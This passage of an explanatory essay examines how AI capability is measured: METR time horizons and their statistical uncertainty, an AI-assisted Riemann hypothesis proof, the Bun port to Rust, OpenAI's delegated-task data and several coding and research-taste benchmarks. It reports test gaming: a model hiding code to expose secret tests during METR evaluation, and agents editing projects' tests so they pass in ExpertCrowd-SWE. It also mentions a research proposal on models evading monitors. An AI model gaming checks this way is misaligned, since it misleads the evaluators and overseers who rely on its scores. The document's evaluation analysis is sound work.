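where p is the chance of success and t is the task's length for people. The fitting finds h and β. When t equals h, the exponent is zero and p is 50%, so h is the 50% horizon. The slope β sets how fast success falls each time the task length doubles. (METR uses natural logarithms, which changes the value of β but not the curve.)

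Suppose a model has a 50% horizon h of 27 hours and, for illustration, a slope β of 0.6. An 80% chance of success on a task of length t means odds of four to one, so β · log₂(h / t) must equal the natural logarithm of 4, which is 1.386. Then log₂(h / t) is 1.386 / 0.6 = 2.31, and t is 27 hours divided by 2^2.31, or about 5.4 hours.

| Length of task for people | Predicted success |
|---|---|
| 8 minutes | 99% |
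| 1 hour | 95% |
| 5.4 hours | 80% |
| 13.5 hours | 65% |
| 27 hours | 50% |
| 54 hours | 35% |

The 80% horizon is much shorter than the 50% horizon because the chance of success falls slowly as tasks get longer. Halving a task's length from 27 hours to 13.5 raises the chance of success by only 15 percentage points. With a slope of 1, the 80% horizon would be 10.3 hours. The slope of 0.6 is realistic for the models in the 2025 paper, whose 80% horizons were roughly a fifth of their 50% horizons. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the Anthropic model that did best in that study, had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of about 15 minutes.

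When a model's success rate falls only gradually as tasks get longer, that is partly a sign that its abilities are uneven. If tasks that take people equally long were equally hard for a model, its success rate would drop steeply at some length. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* shows that GPT-5, an OpenAI model from 2025, didn't fit that pattern. Its 50% horizon, the task length at which it is expected to succeed half the time, was about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

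### The November 2026 results

By spring 2026 the best models were close to exceeding what METR's tasks could measure. The suite METR (2026) released in January had 228 tasks, but only 31 take people eight hours or longer. Claude Opus 4.6, released soon afterwards, had a 50% horizon of about 12 hours. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives the 95% confidence interval as 5.3 to 66 hours. METR came to consider any estimate above 16 hours on these tasks unreliable.

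In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (20 November 2026), Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported 50% horizons of up to 27 hours for public models on METR's new, harder tasks with checkable answers. They estimate that horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing tenfold in a year. Kwa and colleagues had found a doubling time of seven months for 2019 to 2025. Models now usually match or beat the skilled people who attempted METR's coding and optimisation tasks, where the goal in optimisation is to get the best result on some number, such as a program's running time.

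Cotra, who now works at METR, forecast in January that the longest horizon would be 24 hours at the end of 2026, but by March thought this was much too low. The November figure is close to the January forecast, but it comes from harder tasks, so the two aren't directly comparable.

Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarizes MIT Technology Review's coverage, reports that models did less well at designing evaluations and scoring philosophical arguments. It also reports that OpenAI's models did less well on work assigned by the company's employees than on METR's original tasks.

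A 27-hour horizon refers to how long a task takes people, not how long the model works. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. The people METR times are also new to the project, so the horizon doesn't mean that a model can replace an experienced employee for 27 hours. Kwa and colleagues tested how much this matters on real fixes to METR's own software. Contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the code's maintainers, and the agents' success rates fitted the contractors' times better. If the same ratio held for longer tasks, a maintainer might do a contractor's 27-hour task in 1.5 to 5.5 hours.

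### How certain the horizons are

The human times are a large source of uncertainty. In a March note on its statistical assumptions, METR (2026) estimates that 80% of individual timings are within about a factor of three of a task's true length. When a task has no usable timing, researchers estimate its length, and 80% of those estimates are within a factor of four. The standard calculation still treats every length as exact.

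*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) redid the calculation to include the uncertainty in human completion times. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every version, but the horizons themselves were much less certain. Their confidence intervals widened by 14%, and a systematic error as large as the usual difference between people would multiply or divide every horizon by 2.3. With an error of that size, a 27-hour horizon could be anywhere from about 12 to 62 hours.

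The trend holds up because an error shared by all the tasks cancels out. If every task takes people twice as long as METR estimates, every model's horizon doubles, but the time between doublings stays the same. An error that grows with task length would not cancel out, and one could arise if stronger people attempted the harder tasks, which ErnestScribbler could not test. In that case, their quick times would make those tasks look shorter than they are, and horizons would have been growing even faster than METR's chart indicates.

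METR also leaves out the times of people who failed, although only 286 of 558 human attempts on the longer tasks in the 2025 study succeeded. Taking the failures into account raises the horizons by 28% to 47% in ErnestScribbler's reanalysis. Random errors in the human times inflate the horizons, since the tasks that appear longest are likely to include many whose lengths are overestimated. In its March note, METR suggests that correcting for this could lower the best models' 50% horizons by around 30%, but it could not rule out no reduction or one as large as 60%.

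People fail too, so a model that succeeds 50% of the time may not be doing worse than they would. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* proposes finding the longest tasks on which a model is more reliable than the people METR tested. On that measure, horizons doubled every 1.9 months, compared with 6.8 months for the 50% horizon over the same period. This measure is closer to what most people mean by matching an expert, but it depends on where the human and model curves cross, and a small error in either curve can move that point a long way.

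The 80% horizon is less certain than the 50% horizon. In its March note, METR tried other reasonable curves, some of which doubled the 80% horizon of recent models. *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* argues instead that METR's 80% horizons are roughly ten times too high. METR's curve describes a task of typical difficulty for its length, but the hard tasks of each length lower reliability more than the easy ones raise it. Depending on the statistical model, the 5.4 hours in the example above could become almost 11 hours or about half an hour.

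Part of the trouble is that one curve has to fit both easy and hard tasks. In the March note, when the analyst counted Opus 4.6's few failures on tasks under 15 minutes as successes, its estimated 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9 because the best-fitting curve became steeper. The choice of tasks matters even more. Excluding the public tasks lowered the same model's horizon to 7 hours 11 minutes, almost entirely because this removed a handful of optimisation tasks on which it did very well.

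Each doubling of the time horizon may not represent the same amount of progress either. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of the time humans take. Tasks that take humans 30 minutes were barely harder for the models than tasks that take 2 minutes. Moving from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than moving from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Some of the earlier growth in horizons may have come from models crossing this easier range, but the best models passed it long before 2026.

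These uncertainties affect estimates of how far models are ahead of or behind people. A claim that a model can do "27 hours of work", for example, depends on many debatable choices. The uncertainties have much less effect on the finding that models have rapidly improved at long tasks with checkable results.

### Open problems in mathematics

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. He found it with Claude, the company's AI model, according to *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Understanding AI, 2026). Bernhard Riemann's 1859 conjecture says where a certain function equals zero, which determines how regularly the prime numbers are spread out.

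Mathematicians had picked out the problem long before language models existed. The proof was checked in Lean, a proof-checking program, where it ran to 17 million lines. The Lean and Mathlib communities (2026) certified it the next day after several independent checks, as reported in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*. A 76,000-line version followed on 25 November. In *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, Michael Rubinstein (2026), an outside mathematician, confirmed both versions with computer checks. The first version's length did not affect its validity, because Lean checks whether each step follows, not whether a proof is short or easy to understand.

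Alpöge and Claude shared the work of choosing an approach, so neither deserves sole credit for the strategy. In *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) quotes Alpöge's account of guiding the approach until "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line".

A count across many problems is more informative than a single famous proof, which could be a fluke. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, a post from early December, djbinder (2026) ranked open problems by how often papers mention them. Mathematicians and AI systems had resolved 32 of the top 100 in the previous six months, more than in the whole period from 1992 to 2025, when the record for one year was four. djbinder connects the jump with a wave of AI results.

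Here too, people had chosen the problems by posing them and writing about them for years. Other mathematicians can check a solution by reading it, and Lean can check it once someone has written it in Lean. The ranking favours famous problems, which AI companies have good reason to try to solve, so 32% is not an estimate for open problems in general.

Among the top 300 problems, djbinder found that counterexamples made up a fifth of the AI results, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade. A computer can search for counterexamples by trying many cases, for instance by testing a claim about all numbers on one number after another. But djbinder's figures don't support the idea that models mostly succeed this way. Models must therefore often be finding a workable line of argument, which is harder to do by trying cases.

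### Porting Bun to Rust

Bun is a widely used program for running JavaScript. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, its creator, Jarred Sumner (2026), describes how Claude, supervised by one engineer, ported about 535,000 lines of its code from the programming language Zig to Rust in 11 days. That averages almost 49,000 lines a day, far more than one person could read carefully, so the engineer must have relied heavily on automatic checks.

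Sumner chose the project, and a port is unusually easy to check because the old program already does what the new one should do. Engineers can run both on the same input, compare the results, and reuse any test that checks only the program's behaviour. Rust's compiler also rejects many kinds of memory-handling mistakes. An agent can use each error message or failed test to decide what to fix next.

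It would have been much harder to check whether Bun should move to Rust at all. That is a technical tradeoff between the effect on several years of maintenance and the cost and risk of a rewrite. Fast, cheap porting changes the tradeoff, because a team that can rewrite a program in 11 days has less to lose from choosing the wrong language.

### Conditions for success, and the judgement within them

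In the METR tasks, the mathematics and the Bun port, somebody had set the goal before the model began, and the model could make many attempts without much harm. A failed proof or a program that doesn't compile wastes computing time, but nobody has to keep using it, as a company would with a bad database design.

These conditions are uncommon in ordinary work. Kwa and colleagues rated METR's longer tasks on 16 kinds of "messiness", such as a novel situation, limited resources or the need to coordinate with others in real time. The average task had 3.2 of them and none had more than eight, while writing a good research paper would have 9 to 15. Each additional kind lowered the models' success rate by about eight percentage points, after allowing for the task's length. But within the range METR could test, models had improved about as fast on the messier tasks as on the tidier ones.

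The check has to be reliable as well as automatic. METR (2026) began measuring the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before its release in June and found that the result depended heavily on how the evaluators treated cheating. In one task the model hid code in its trial submissions that revealed the secret tests, and in another it extracted source code that described the expected answer. A program that marked only the final result would have counted these as successes. METR uses automatic searches to flag suspicious attempts, which several people then review, so even a score from checkable tasks depends partly on human judgement. Lean leaves much less room for this kind of cheating in mathematical proofs, provided someone has confirmed that the formal statement correctly expresses the conjecture.

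Models working towards a fixed goal also have to make some choices that look a lot like judgement. An agent working on an eight-hour task, for example, must decide which approach to try first and when to abandon it. Kwa and colleagues classified the failures of two older OpenAI models, GPT-4 and the later o1. Repeating an action that had already failed accounted for 12 of GPT-4's 31 failures but only 2 of o1's 32. Poor plans or a poor choice of tools accounted for 4 of GPT-4's failures and 6 of o1's. These results suggest that models can become much better at reacting to feedback without an equally clear improvement in planning. They don't show that planning got worse, because the samples are small and o1's failures came from harder tasks.

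Choosing a proof strategy or a lemma is a more impressive case. Judging by the number of problems solved, models now seem to choose well enough, often with human guidance, to succeed where experts had failed for decades. But a model can also try several arguments and drop the ones that fail, so a solved problem doesn't show how good its first choice was. Researchers would need to record the abandoned attempts to tell how much of the success came from choosing well and how much from trying more often.

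Porting Bun from Zig to Rust required a different kind of choice, about which part of the program should own each piece of memory. Zig lets programmers decide for themselves when to release memory, but Rust requires the code to make ownership clear unless the programmer marks a passage as exempt from the usual checks. Two ways of assigning ownership may pass every test of the program's behaviour even though one will make later changes much harder.

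## Choosing between technical options in real engineering work

Suppose a team needs a program that calculates customers' bills, and can build it in two ways. Design A takes 2 weeks to build and 1 week for each later change. Design B takes 5 weeks, because the engineers first separate the parts that are likely to change, but each later change then takes only a quarter of a week. After n changes the team has spent 2 + n weeks on A or 5 + n/4 weeks on B. The two are equal when

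2 + n = 5 + n/4,

which gives n = 4.

| Later changes | Total weeks, design A | Total weeks, design B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 5 |
| 4 | 6 | 6 |
| 12 | 14 | 8 |

The right choice therefore depends on a forecast of how often the billing rules will change. Tests of the program's present behaviour can't show which design is right. Both designs produce correct bills and pass, so an agent gets the same mark whichever it picks.

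Planning for the most likely future can also be a mistake. Say there is a 60% chance that the company drops the product after one change and a 40% chance that it keeps the product through 12 changes. A is better in the more likely case. But the expected number of changes is 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 12 = 5.4, which is above the break-even point, and the expected time is 7.4 weeks for A and 6.35 for B. Any current model can do this arithmetic, but it takes judgement to realise that the number of changes matters and to estimate it sensibly.

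Hardly anyone records decisions like this one in a form that researchers could score, so the evidence on how well models make them is mostly indirect. It comes from companies' data on the work they give to agents and from benchmarks designed to reproduce what a senior engineer would accept.

### Delegated tasks at OpenAI

In its November report on research acceleration, OpenAI estimated how often agents finish real work tasks that employees give them without a person stepping in, and grouped the tasks by how long they would have taken a person. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), the estimated success rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October on tasks of two to four human hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours.

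For an earlier report in September, OpenAI drew a random 2% of conversations from January to July 2026. It updated its methodology for the March-to-October comparison. Sampling real use has a big advantage over writing a benchmark, since nobody has picked the tasks for being tidy or easy to mark. The drawback is that both numbers in each result are estimates. OpenAI estimates how much human effort a task would have needed, whereas METR mostly measures it.

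METR's curve relating success to task length roughly translates these percentages into time horizons. The calculation below places each group of tasks at its geometric midpoint (2.8 or 5.7 hours) and draws the curve through the two points.

| | March | October |
|---|---|---|
| Success on tasks of 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| Success on tasks of 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |
| Implied 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes |
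| Implied 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

By this estimate, the 50% horizon grew 2.6-fold in seven months, but the 80% horizon barely changed. Success rates improved proportionally more on the longer tasks, which flattened the curve of success against task length. Agents may have become much better at long tasks without becoming much more reliable on short ones. The 80% figures are sensitive to small changes in the data, though, because they come from extending the curve well below the shortest task measured. If October's success rate on the longer tasks had been 33% instead of 35%, the implied 80% horizon would be 24 minutes.

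Success also varied widely by type of work. EconoTimes reports that between 1 August and 18 October, agents succeeded without help on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs for problems, and on 25% of those that involved writing code for model inference and serving. Problems in a training run, the long computation that produces a model, can show up in a handful of graphs. Inference and serving code runs the finished model for users, and the engineers who write it have to trade response time against the number of users each chip can handle, and memory use against accuracy.

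The difference between 79% and 25% could reflect weak judgement about tradeoffs, but other explanations fit just as well. Inference code may involve longer tasks, larger codebases or specialised hardware that an agent can't easily test on. Speed is also among the easiest things in engineering to measure, and METR's results show that models do very well at optimisation when somebody has set up the measurement for them. Separating these explanations would require knowing why the unsuccessful attempts failed.

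OpenAI's measure is success without human intervention, so the other 75% were not necessarily failures, although *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) describes them that way. An agent that writes a good first version and needs one correction from an engineer has not succeeded by this measure, even though it may have saved the engineer most of a day.

Researchers may also have changed what they delegate, as OpenAI cautions, so the rise since March can't be attributed to better agents alone. The success rate would rise if people learned what agents are good at and stopped handing over hopeless tasks, but it would fall if they came to trust agents with harder ones. If a tenth of all delegated work moved from inference code to monitoring, overall success would rise by 5.4 percentage points with no change in the agents. About 43% of the work would have to move to produce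 the whole 23-point rise. That seems unlikely over seven months, but smaller changes in what people delegate within each type of work could add to the effect.

The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports that researchers interviewed by OpenAI criticised the agents' research judgement and complained of "AI slop", a common term for output that looks finished but is careless or padded. They said people had come up with the ideas sampled from the work behind GPT-6 Astra, but that Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, had helped produce key insights for training that model's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. One researcher had "no confidence" that people's advantage in coming up with ideas would last.

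These opinions come from people who work with the agents every day. In a survey for the same report, the median researcher would have given up 40% of the team's headcount to keep frontier coding agents. People who value a tool that highly and still complain about its judgement are fairly credible. However, their complaints don't show how often the agents choose badly. An engineer will probably remember the agent that added three unnecessary layers to a program and forget the twenty that made an acceptable choice. The interviews also don't compare the agents with human colleagues, who write careless code too.

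### Naam's comparison with the benchmarks

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) uses the OpenAI data and figures from Google's model card for Gemini 4 Argon to argue that benchmarks greatly exaggerate what agents can do at work. Naam calculates that, at 80% success, benchmark-based horizons are 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times as long as Google's. For the strongest models as of 1 September, the benchmark-based 80% horizon would be 26.7 hours, or 133 times OpenAI's central estimate.

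Dividing 26.7 hours by 133 gives an internal horizon of about 12 minutes, close to the 16 minutes from the rough calculation above. If the ratio of 33 also uses this 12-minute horizon, the benchmark horizon is about 6.6 hours. An engineer who wants 80% reliability could then trust an agent with a task that takes most of a working day according to the benchmarks, but only with one that takes about 12 minutes according to OpenAI's experience.

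Naam's explanation is that evaluators have to use tasks that a machine can mark as right or wrong, which biases benchmarks towards clear-cut problems and away from messy real work. This is plausible and agrees with METR's own finding that models succeed less often on messier tasks. But the size of the ratio depends on several choices that have little to do with how messy the tasks are.

Naam estimated the benchmark horizons from models' scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) rather than taking them directly from METR's tests. ECI combines results from many benchmarks into one number. METR horizons grow roughly exponentially as the index rises, so a modest error in the index changes the estimated horizon by a multiplicative factor. Naam's addendum on criticisms of the post includes the objection that ECI might not be the ideal measure.

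The METR horizons used in the conversion are least certain at the 80% success rate. One reanalysis, described earlier, argued that METR's 80% horizons are roughly ten times too high. If that is right, the ratio of 33 falls to about 3, and most of the gap between benchmarks and work came from an error in drawing the benchmark curve.

METR and OpenAI may also be measuring different people's time. METR's hours are for newcomers to a project, who were 5 to 18 times slower than maintainers when METR compared them. If OpenAI's estimates of human effort are for researchers who already know the code, each of its hours corresponds to several of METR's. This could explain the whole discrepancy at 50% success, because a maintainer would need about 1.5 to 5.4 hours for METR's 27-hour tasks, and OpenAI's October figures imply 2.2 hours. At 80% success, dividing the benchmark horizon by 5 to 18 would still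 leave it two to seven times too long to match OpenAI's figures.

Some delegated tasks may also be impossible. An employee might ask an agent to fix a fault that lies in another team's system, or to reproduce a result that was never real. Benchmark writers remove such tasks, because somebody has to show that every benchmark task has a solution. If a fifth of delegated tasks were impossible, no agent could exceed 80% success at any task length. Taking impossible tasks out of the October figures raises the implied 80% horizon from 16 minutes to 26 if they make up a tenth of the total, and to 44 if they make up a fifth. This assumes that impossible tasks are equally common at both lengths. Even the larger correction leaves a ratio of about 12.

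Critics have also suggested that Anthropic may be far ahead of OpenAI and Google, in which case data from those two companies would understate what the best agents can do. This could matter for the ratio of 133, which compares OpenAI's experience with the strongest models from any company. It matters much less for the ratio of 33, because Naam matched that benchmark estimate to the models in use.

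Changes in what researchers delegate to agents affect Naam's claim about growth more than the claim about the size of the gap. OpenAI's internal 80% horizon grew far more slowly between June and October than the forecasts implied. This could be because agents had stopped improving at dependable work, or because researchers had responded to better agents by giving them tasks of the same length that were less clearly specified.

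Several of these corrections together could explain the entire gap, although nobody has shown that they do. The safest reading is that a benchmark horizon is a poor guide to how long a task an employee can delegate without checking on it, perhaps off by a factor of ten or more. It is unknown how much of that factor comes from weak judgement. Missing background knowledge and unreliability could account for much of it.

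### ExpertCrowd-SWE

A benchmark can control for some of these problems by giving every model the same task, one known to have a solution. For *ExpertCrowd-SWE*, Vrdoljak, Singh and colleagues (2026) had practising engineers write 100 change requests for real software, most of it open-source, and marked the resulting changes roughly as a project's maintainers would. Maintainers decide which changes go into a project, and often have to live with them for years.

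Coding benchmarks usually take bugs that people have already fixed in public and grade new attempts with the tests that came with each fix. Those tests confirm one particular solution, so they may reject another good solution or accept an incomplete one. SWE-bench Verified was the standard benchmark of this kind until February 2026, when an OpenAI audit cited by Vrdoljak and colleagues found material problems in the tests or problem statements for 59.4% of the 138 problems it examined.

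An ExpertCrowd request describes what the engineer wants but never how to do it. The median request is 148 words long, while the median reference solution, which the task's author wrote, changes 471 lines. The rules for authors list four legitimate ways to make a task hard, and two of them require judgement similar to that needed for the billing program. One is a real tradeoff, in which making something faster sacrifices something the request requires the agent to keep. The other is a chain of work in which an early decision shapes the later steps. A task may also depend on an unwritten convention, provided the agent could discover it by reading the code.

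Each task has a list of criteria with weights that add up to 1. Most are automatic checks of what the changed program does. Two further rules represent the things a maintainer would insist on. A failed "blocker" caps the score below full credit, and a failed "gate" reduces it to zero:

- If any gate fails, the score is 0.
- If a blocker fails, the score is min(Σ wᵢcᵢ, κ).
- Otherwise, the score is Σ wᵢcᵢ.

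Here cᵢ is the mark on criterion i, wᵢ is its weight and κ is the cap. For example, a task might ask an agent to speed up a database without losing any data in a crash, with crash safety as a blocker and a cap of 0.6. An agent that meets criteria worth 0.8 but loses data scores 0.6. If it also edits the project's existing tests to make them pass, and a gate forbids this, it scores 0.

Vrdoljak and colleagues ran seven models five times on each task in October 2026.

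| Model | Mean score | Tasks with full credit at least once | Tasks with full credit all five times | Points lost to blockers and gates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 67.3% | 47 | 9 | 3.7 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 63.7% | 36 | 15 | 2.9 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 46.5% | 25 | 1 | 2.4 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 40.0% | 9 | 1 | 1.6 |
| Qwen 3.8 Max | 33.5% | 5 | 0 | 1.2 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 32.5% | 9 | 0 | 1.1 |
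| Grok 4.6 | 32.2% | 4 | 0 | 2.9 |

Scores on ExpertCrowd-SWE span 35 points. Four of the models span 34.8 points on this benchmark but were within 0.9 points of one another on DeepSWE, another recent benchmark of original coding tasks. The two benchmarks differ in their tasks, tools and scoring, so the comparison is only suggestive. Still, a buyer who relied on DeepSWE would think DeepSeek V4.1 Flash about as good as Claude Opus 5.5, but it earns half as much credit on ExpertCrowd-SWE.

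About one run in ten broke a maintainer's rule. A failed blocker capped the score in 7.8% of runs, and a failed gate reduced it to zero in 2.3%. In some of these runs the agent edited the project's own tests to make them pass. In others it broke a property that the request said must be kept, in effect making a tradeoff that the engineer had ruled out. Opus 5.5 lost more points to blockers and gates than any other model, partly because its other marks were higher and it had more to lose.

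However, blockers and gates account for only 3.7 of the 32.7 points that Opus 5.5 lost, or about a ninth. It lost the rest on ordinary criteria, by leaving out part of the requested behaviour or getting it wrong. Most of the lost points are therefore better described as incomplete problem-solving than as bad taste in design, though an early design mistake could have caused some of the later errors.

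Opus 5.5 also seems quite unreliable across repeated runs. It earned full credit at least once on 47 tasks but on all five attempts on only 9, so on 38 tasks it found a complete solution in some attempts and not in others. Picking its best attempt on each task would raise its score from 67.3% to 80.9%. Weak judgement should instead produce the same failure on every attempt.

One task does show that pattern. It concerns Asynq, a library for running background jobs, and requires the model to decide how cancelling a job should interact with the result of the code that was handling it. Opus 5.5 and Grok 4.6 scored zero on all five runs, whereas DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, which ranks sixth overall, averaged 75.6%. Vrdoljak and colleagues give it as the clearest case of a gate catching behaviour that would have passed ordinary tests. It is a good example of jaggedness, because the best model consistently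 fails at something a much weaker one can do, but it is only one task in a hundred.

The benchmark doesn't show how the models compare with engineers. Each task's author had solved it but knew the codebase well, and Vrdoljak and colleagues do not report scores for engineers seeing the code for the first time. They also selected the final tasks for being difficult for current models, so the 35-point gap between the best and worst models is more informative than the absolute scores.

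Above all, the decisions in it still had to be checkable. Reviewers rejected drafts that relied only on an AI judge, and they rejected some tasks because their graders were weak, broken or based purely on opinion. Criteria marked by a language model carry less than 1% of the total weight. The graders mostly don't inspect a program's internal structure, so any reasonable solution can earn full marks. This is fair to unusual solutions and makes the scores more trustworthy, but it also means that designs A and B of the billing program would both score 100%.

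### Tests of maintainability

A test has to include some of the later changes to distinguish option A from option B. *SlopCodeBench* (2026) does this by having coding agents work on the same program over many rounds. It uses black-box tests, which check only what the program does, and separately measures code quality by verbosity and "structural erosion", the decay of the program's organisation. Quality problems accumulated over the rounds.

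An agent in this position has to work with the results of its earlier choices, which is normal in engineering but rare in benchmarks. A shortcut that saved time in one round may make the work harder a few rounds later. As in the billing example, the main difficulty is deciding how many changes to test. With two later changes, design A takes 4 weeks and B takes 5.5, so an agent that built B would seem to have wasted its effort. With eight, A takes 10 weeks and B takes 7. The number of rounds therefore partly determines which design counts as good judgement. A fair test would tell the agent roughly how much change to expect, or include clues that would let a sensible engineer estimate it.

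Measures such as verbosity are also proxies for what engineers care about, which is how much work the next change will take. Long code is often harder to change, but short code can be so dense that engineers avoid changing it. Training models to score well on verbosity might therefore produce shorter code that is no easier to maintain. Researchers could measure maintainability directly by asking engineers or agents who have not seen the finished programs to make the same change to each, and recording the effort required. This is expensive with engineers but now fairly cheap with agents.

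Human review can catch some of what tests miss. In August 2025, METR published a small study in which an agent using Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 real tasks from open-source projects. It passed the maintainers' tests on 38% of them, but reviewers found none of its work ready to merge. The usual problems were thin test coverage, missing documentation and untidy formatting, which are faults of finish more than of design. The model is several generations old, and a current agent given a checklist would probably avoid most of these problems. Still, the study shows that passing the tests and satisfying a maintainer can be very different standards.

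### Picking from a list of proposals

*SWE-Lancer*, a benchmark that OpenAI researchers released in February 2025, directly tested how well models choose between technical options. Its 1,488 tasks came from freelance jobs, worth a million dollars in total, that a software company had posted on the hiring site Upwork. In 764 of them, the model had to write the code. In the other 724, it acted as the manager and had to pick one of the proposals that freelancers had submitted, given a description of the problem and the existing code. An answer counted as correct if it matched the choice of the manager who had handled the job.

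Models scored higher at choosing between technical options than at writing code. On the public portion of the benchmark, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best model tested, matched the manager's choice on 44.9% of management tasks and wrote acceptable code on 26.2% of programming tasks. This looks like the reverse of the usual pattern, with judgement ahead of problem-solving.

Part of the difference is luck, because a model that picks at random from four proposals is right a quarter of the time, while random code almost never works. If a model either knows the answer or guesses blindly, the share of answers it knows is (s − g) / (1 − g), where s is its score and g is the chance of a lucky guess. With four proposals per task, a score of 44.9% would mean the model knew 26.5% of the answers, which is almost exactly its coding score. With three proposals the figure would be 17%, and with five 31%. So these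 results don't show whether the model was better or worse at choosing than at coding, since equal percentages on such different tasks need not mean equal ability.

A short list also leaves much less to work out for whoever chooses from it. By the time the manager sees the proposals, several freelancers have studied the code and said what they think is causing the problem. Comparing their explanations can expose a mistake that would be hard to spot in a single one. If three proposals treat a symptom and the fourth finds the cause, choosing well mostly requires understanding the bug, which is a problem with a right answer even when a manager is solving it.

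Choosing between other proposals may require a tradeoff, such as between a quick patch and a cleaner but riskier rewrite. The answer key is less reliable in these cases because the manager may have preferred a freelancer with a good record, or taken the first proposal that seemed adequate. A model that disagreed might have chosen better, but nobody can check because the rejected proposals were never built. Agreement with one manager measures how well a model predicts an experienced person's decision, which is worth knowing but isn't quite the same as how well the model decides.

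Choosing between proposals can also be harder than implementing one. An agent that writes code can run it, read the error messages and try again, while a manager with four written proposals has to predict how each would turn out. This disadvantage shrinks as agents get cheaper, because the manager can have all four built and compare them. The comparison helps with judging bugs and speed, but less with maintenance costs, which depend on changes that nobody has requested yet.

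In ordinary work, engineers seldom start with a list of options. The billing team might do better than either A or B by building A first and replacing it with B only if the product is kept after its first change. If the product is dropped, the team has spent 3 weeks. If it is kept, the total is 10.75 weeks: 2 to build A, 1 for the first change, 5 to build B and 2.75 for the remaining eleven changes. With the same 60% chance of the product being dropped as before, the expected time is 6.1 weeks, slightly less than the 6.35 for building B at once. If agents could use the working version of A as a reference and rebuild it as B in one week, as the Bun port suggests they sometimes might, the expected time would fall to 4.5 weeks. Asking a model to choose between A and B would not show whether it could think of this plan, even if it correctly chose B.

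## Judging which research ideas are worth pursuing

A researcher choosing between two ideas often doesn't know whether either will work, unlike the engineers choosing a design for the billing program, who know that both designs would. The researcher's choice requires research taste, which includes strategic taste (choosing the problem) and tactical taste (choosing how to attack it).

Suppose a lab's language model keeps citing papers that don't exist. Deciding that this problem deserves three months of two people's time, ahead of making the model faster, takes strategic taste. The researchers could then filter the training data or reward the model for admitting ignorance, and choosing which to try first takes tactical taste. They will get feedback on the tactical choice within days by counting the fake citations, but they can't find out by counting whether they should have worked on speed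 instead.

### Designing experiments for a given problem

*TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) measured tactical taste on eight unpublished problems typical of advanced AI development. The model under test designed an experiment, a separate coding agent ran it and reported the result, and the model then designed the next one. Every model worked with the same coding agent, so better programming gave no model an advantage. A run ended after 40 hours of computing on an H100, a chip widely used for AI, or 120 hours of elapsed time. Sherburn recruited 24 human experts, at least two per problem, and used the best expert attempt on each problem as the baseline.

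A researcher who reaches the expert's score with half the experimental computing has a "compute multiplier" of 2. Claude Opus 5.5 had a multiplier of 2.3 (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37), and its runs cost about a thirtieth as much as the experts'. The best models' multiplier had doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that, but Sherburn found no such acceleration when measuring final scores instead of computing saved. These results are the strongest evidence that models can have good research taste, at least of the tactical kind.

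But Sherburn chose the problems and decided how to score them, so the model never had to decide whether a problem was worth solving. It could also see after each experiment whether its approach was working, much as an agent can when it optimises a program's running time.

Models seem to do worse when they must propose an approach before running any experiments. *IdeaTaste* (2026) compared more than 90,000 AI proposals with the work of human researchers in the same four areas. The models chose many of the same tasks and methods as people but rarely arrived at the same concrete approaches, reaching only 18% of the human level at matching ideas. Experts who didn't know which proposals came from AI rated the unmatched ones worst, which suggests that these weren't simply good ideas people had overlooked. This fits Sherburn's result if models find good approaches mainly by trying them out.

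### How TASTE works

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tests whether models can pick the better of two research proposals before anyone has run an experiment. The proposals are about AI safety, the study of how to prevent harm from AI systems. Each one describes a problem, some research questions and an approach, so judging it takes both strategic and tactical taste.

Baig and colleagues started with 93 proposals that full-time researchers had written for Anthropic's Fellows Program, a four-month research fellowship. Claude Opus 4.6 inferred questions that might have prompted these proposals, such as how to anticipate attacks that the designers of a safety test never thought of. The team added their own questions and cut the list to 45. Opus 4.6 then wrote 80 new proposals for each question and graded them, keeping 20. An agent picked three of the 20, with some human guidance and partly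 for their resemblance to the human-written proposals, giving 135 proposals in total, each a few hundred words long. One suggested measuring whether a model gets better at evading a monitoring system after seeing the system's side effects, such as delays.

Ten researchers with between six months and four years of experience in AI safety scored the proposals, four of them for each question. A score of 1 meant a typical AI idea and a 5 meant one worthy of a full-time researcher. Only 20 of the 1,071 scores were 5s. The researchers also reported how confident they were, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

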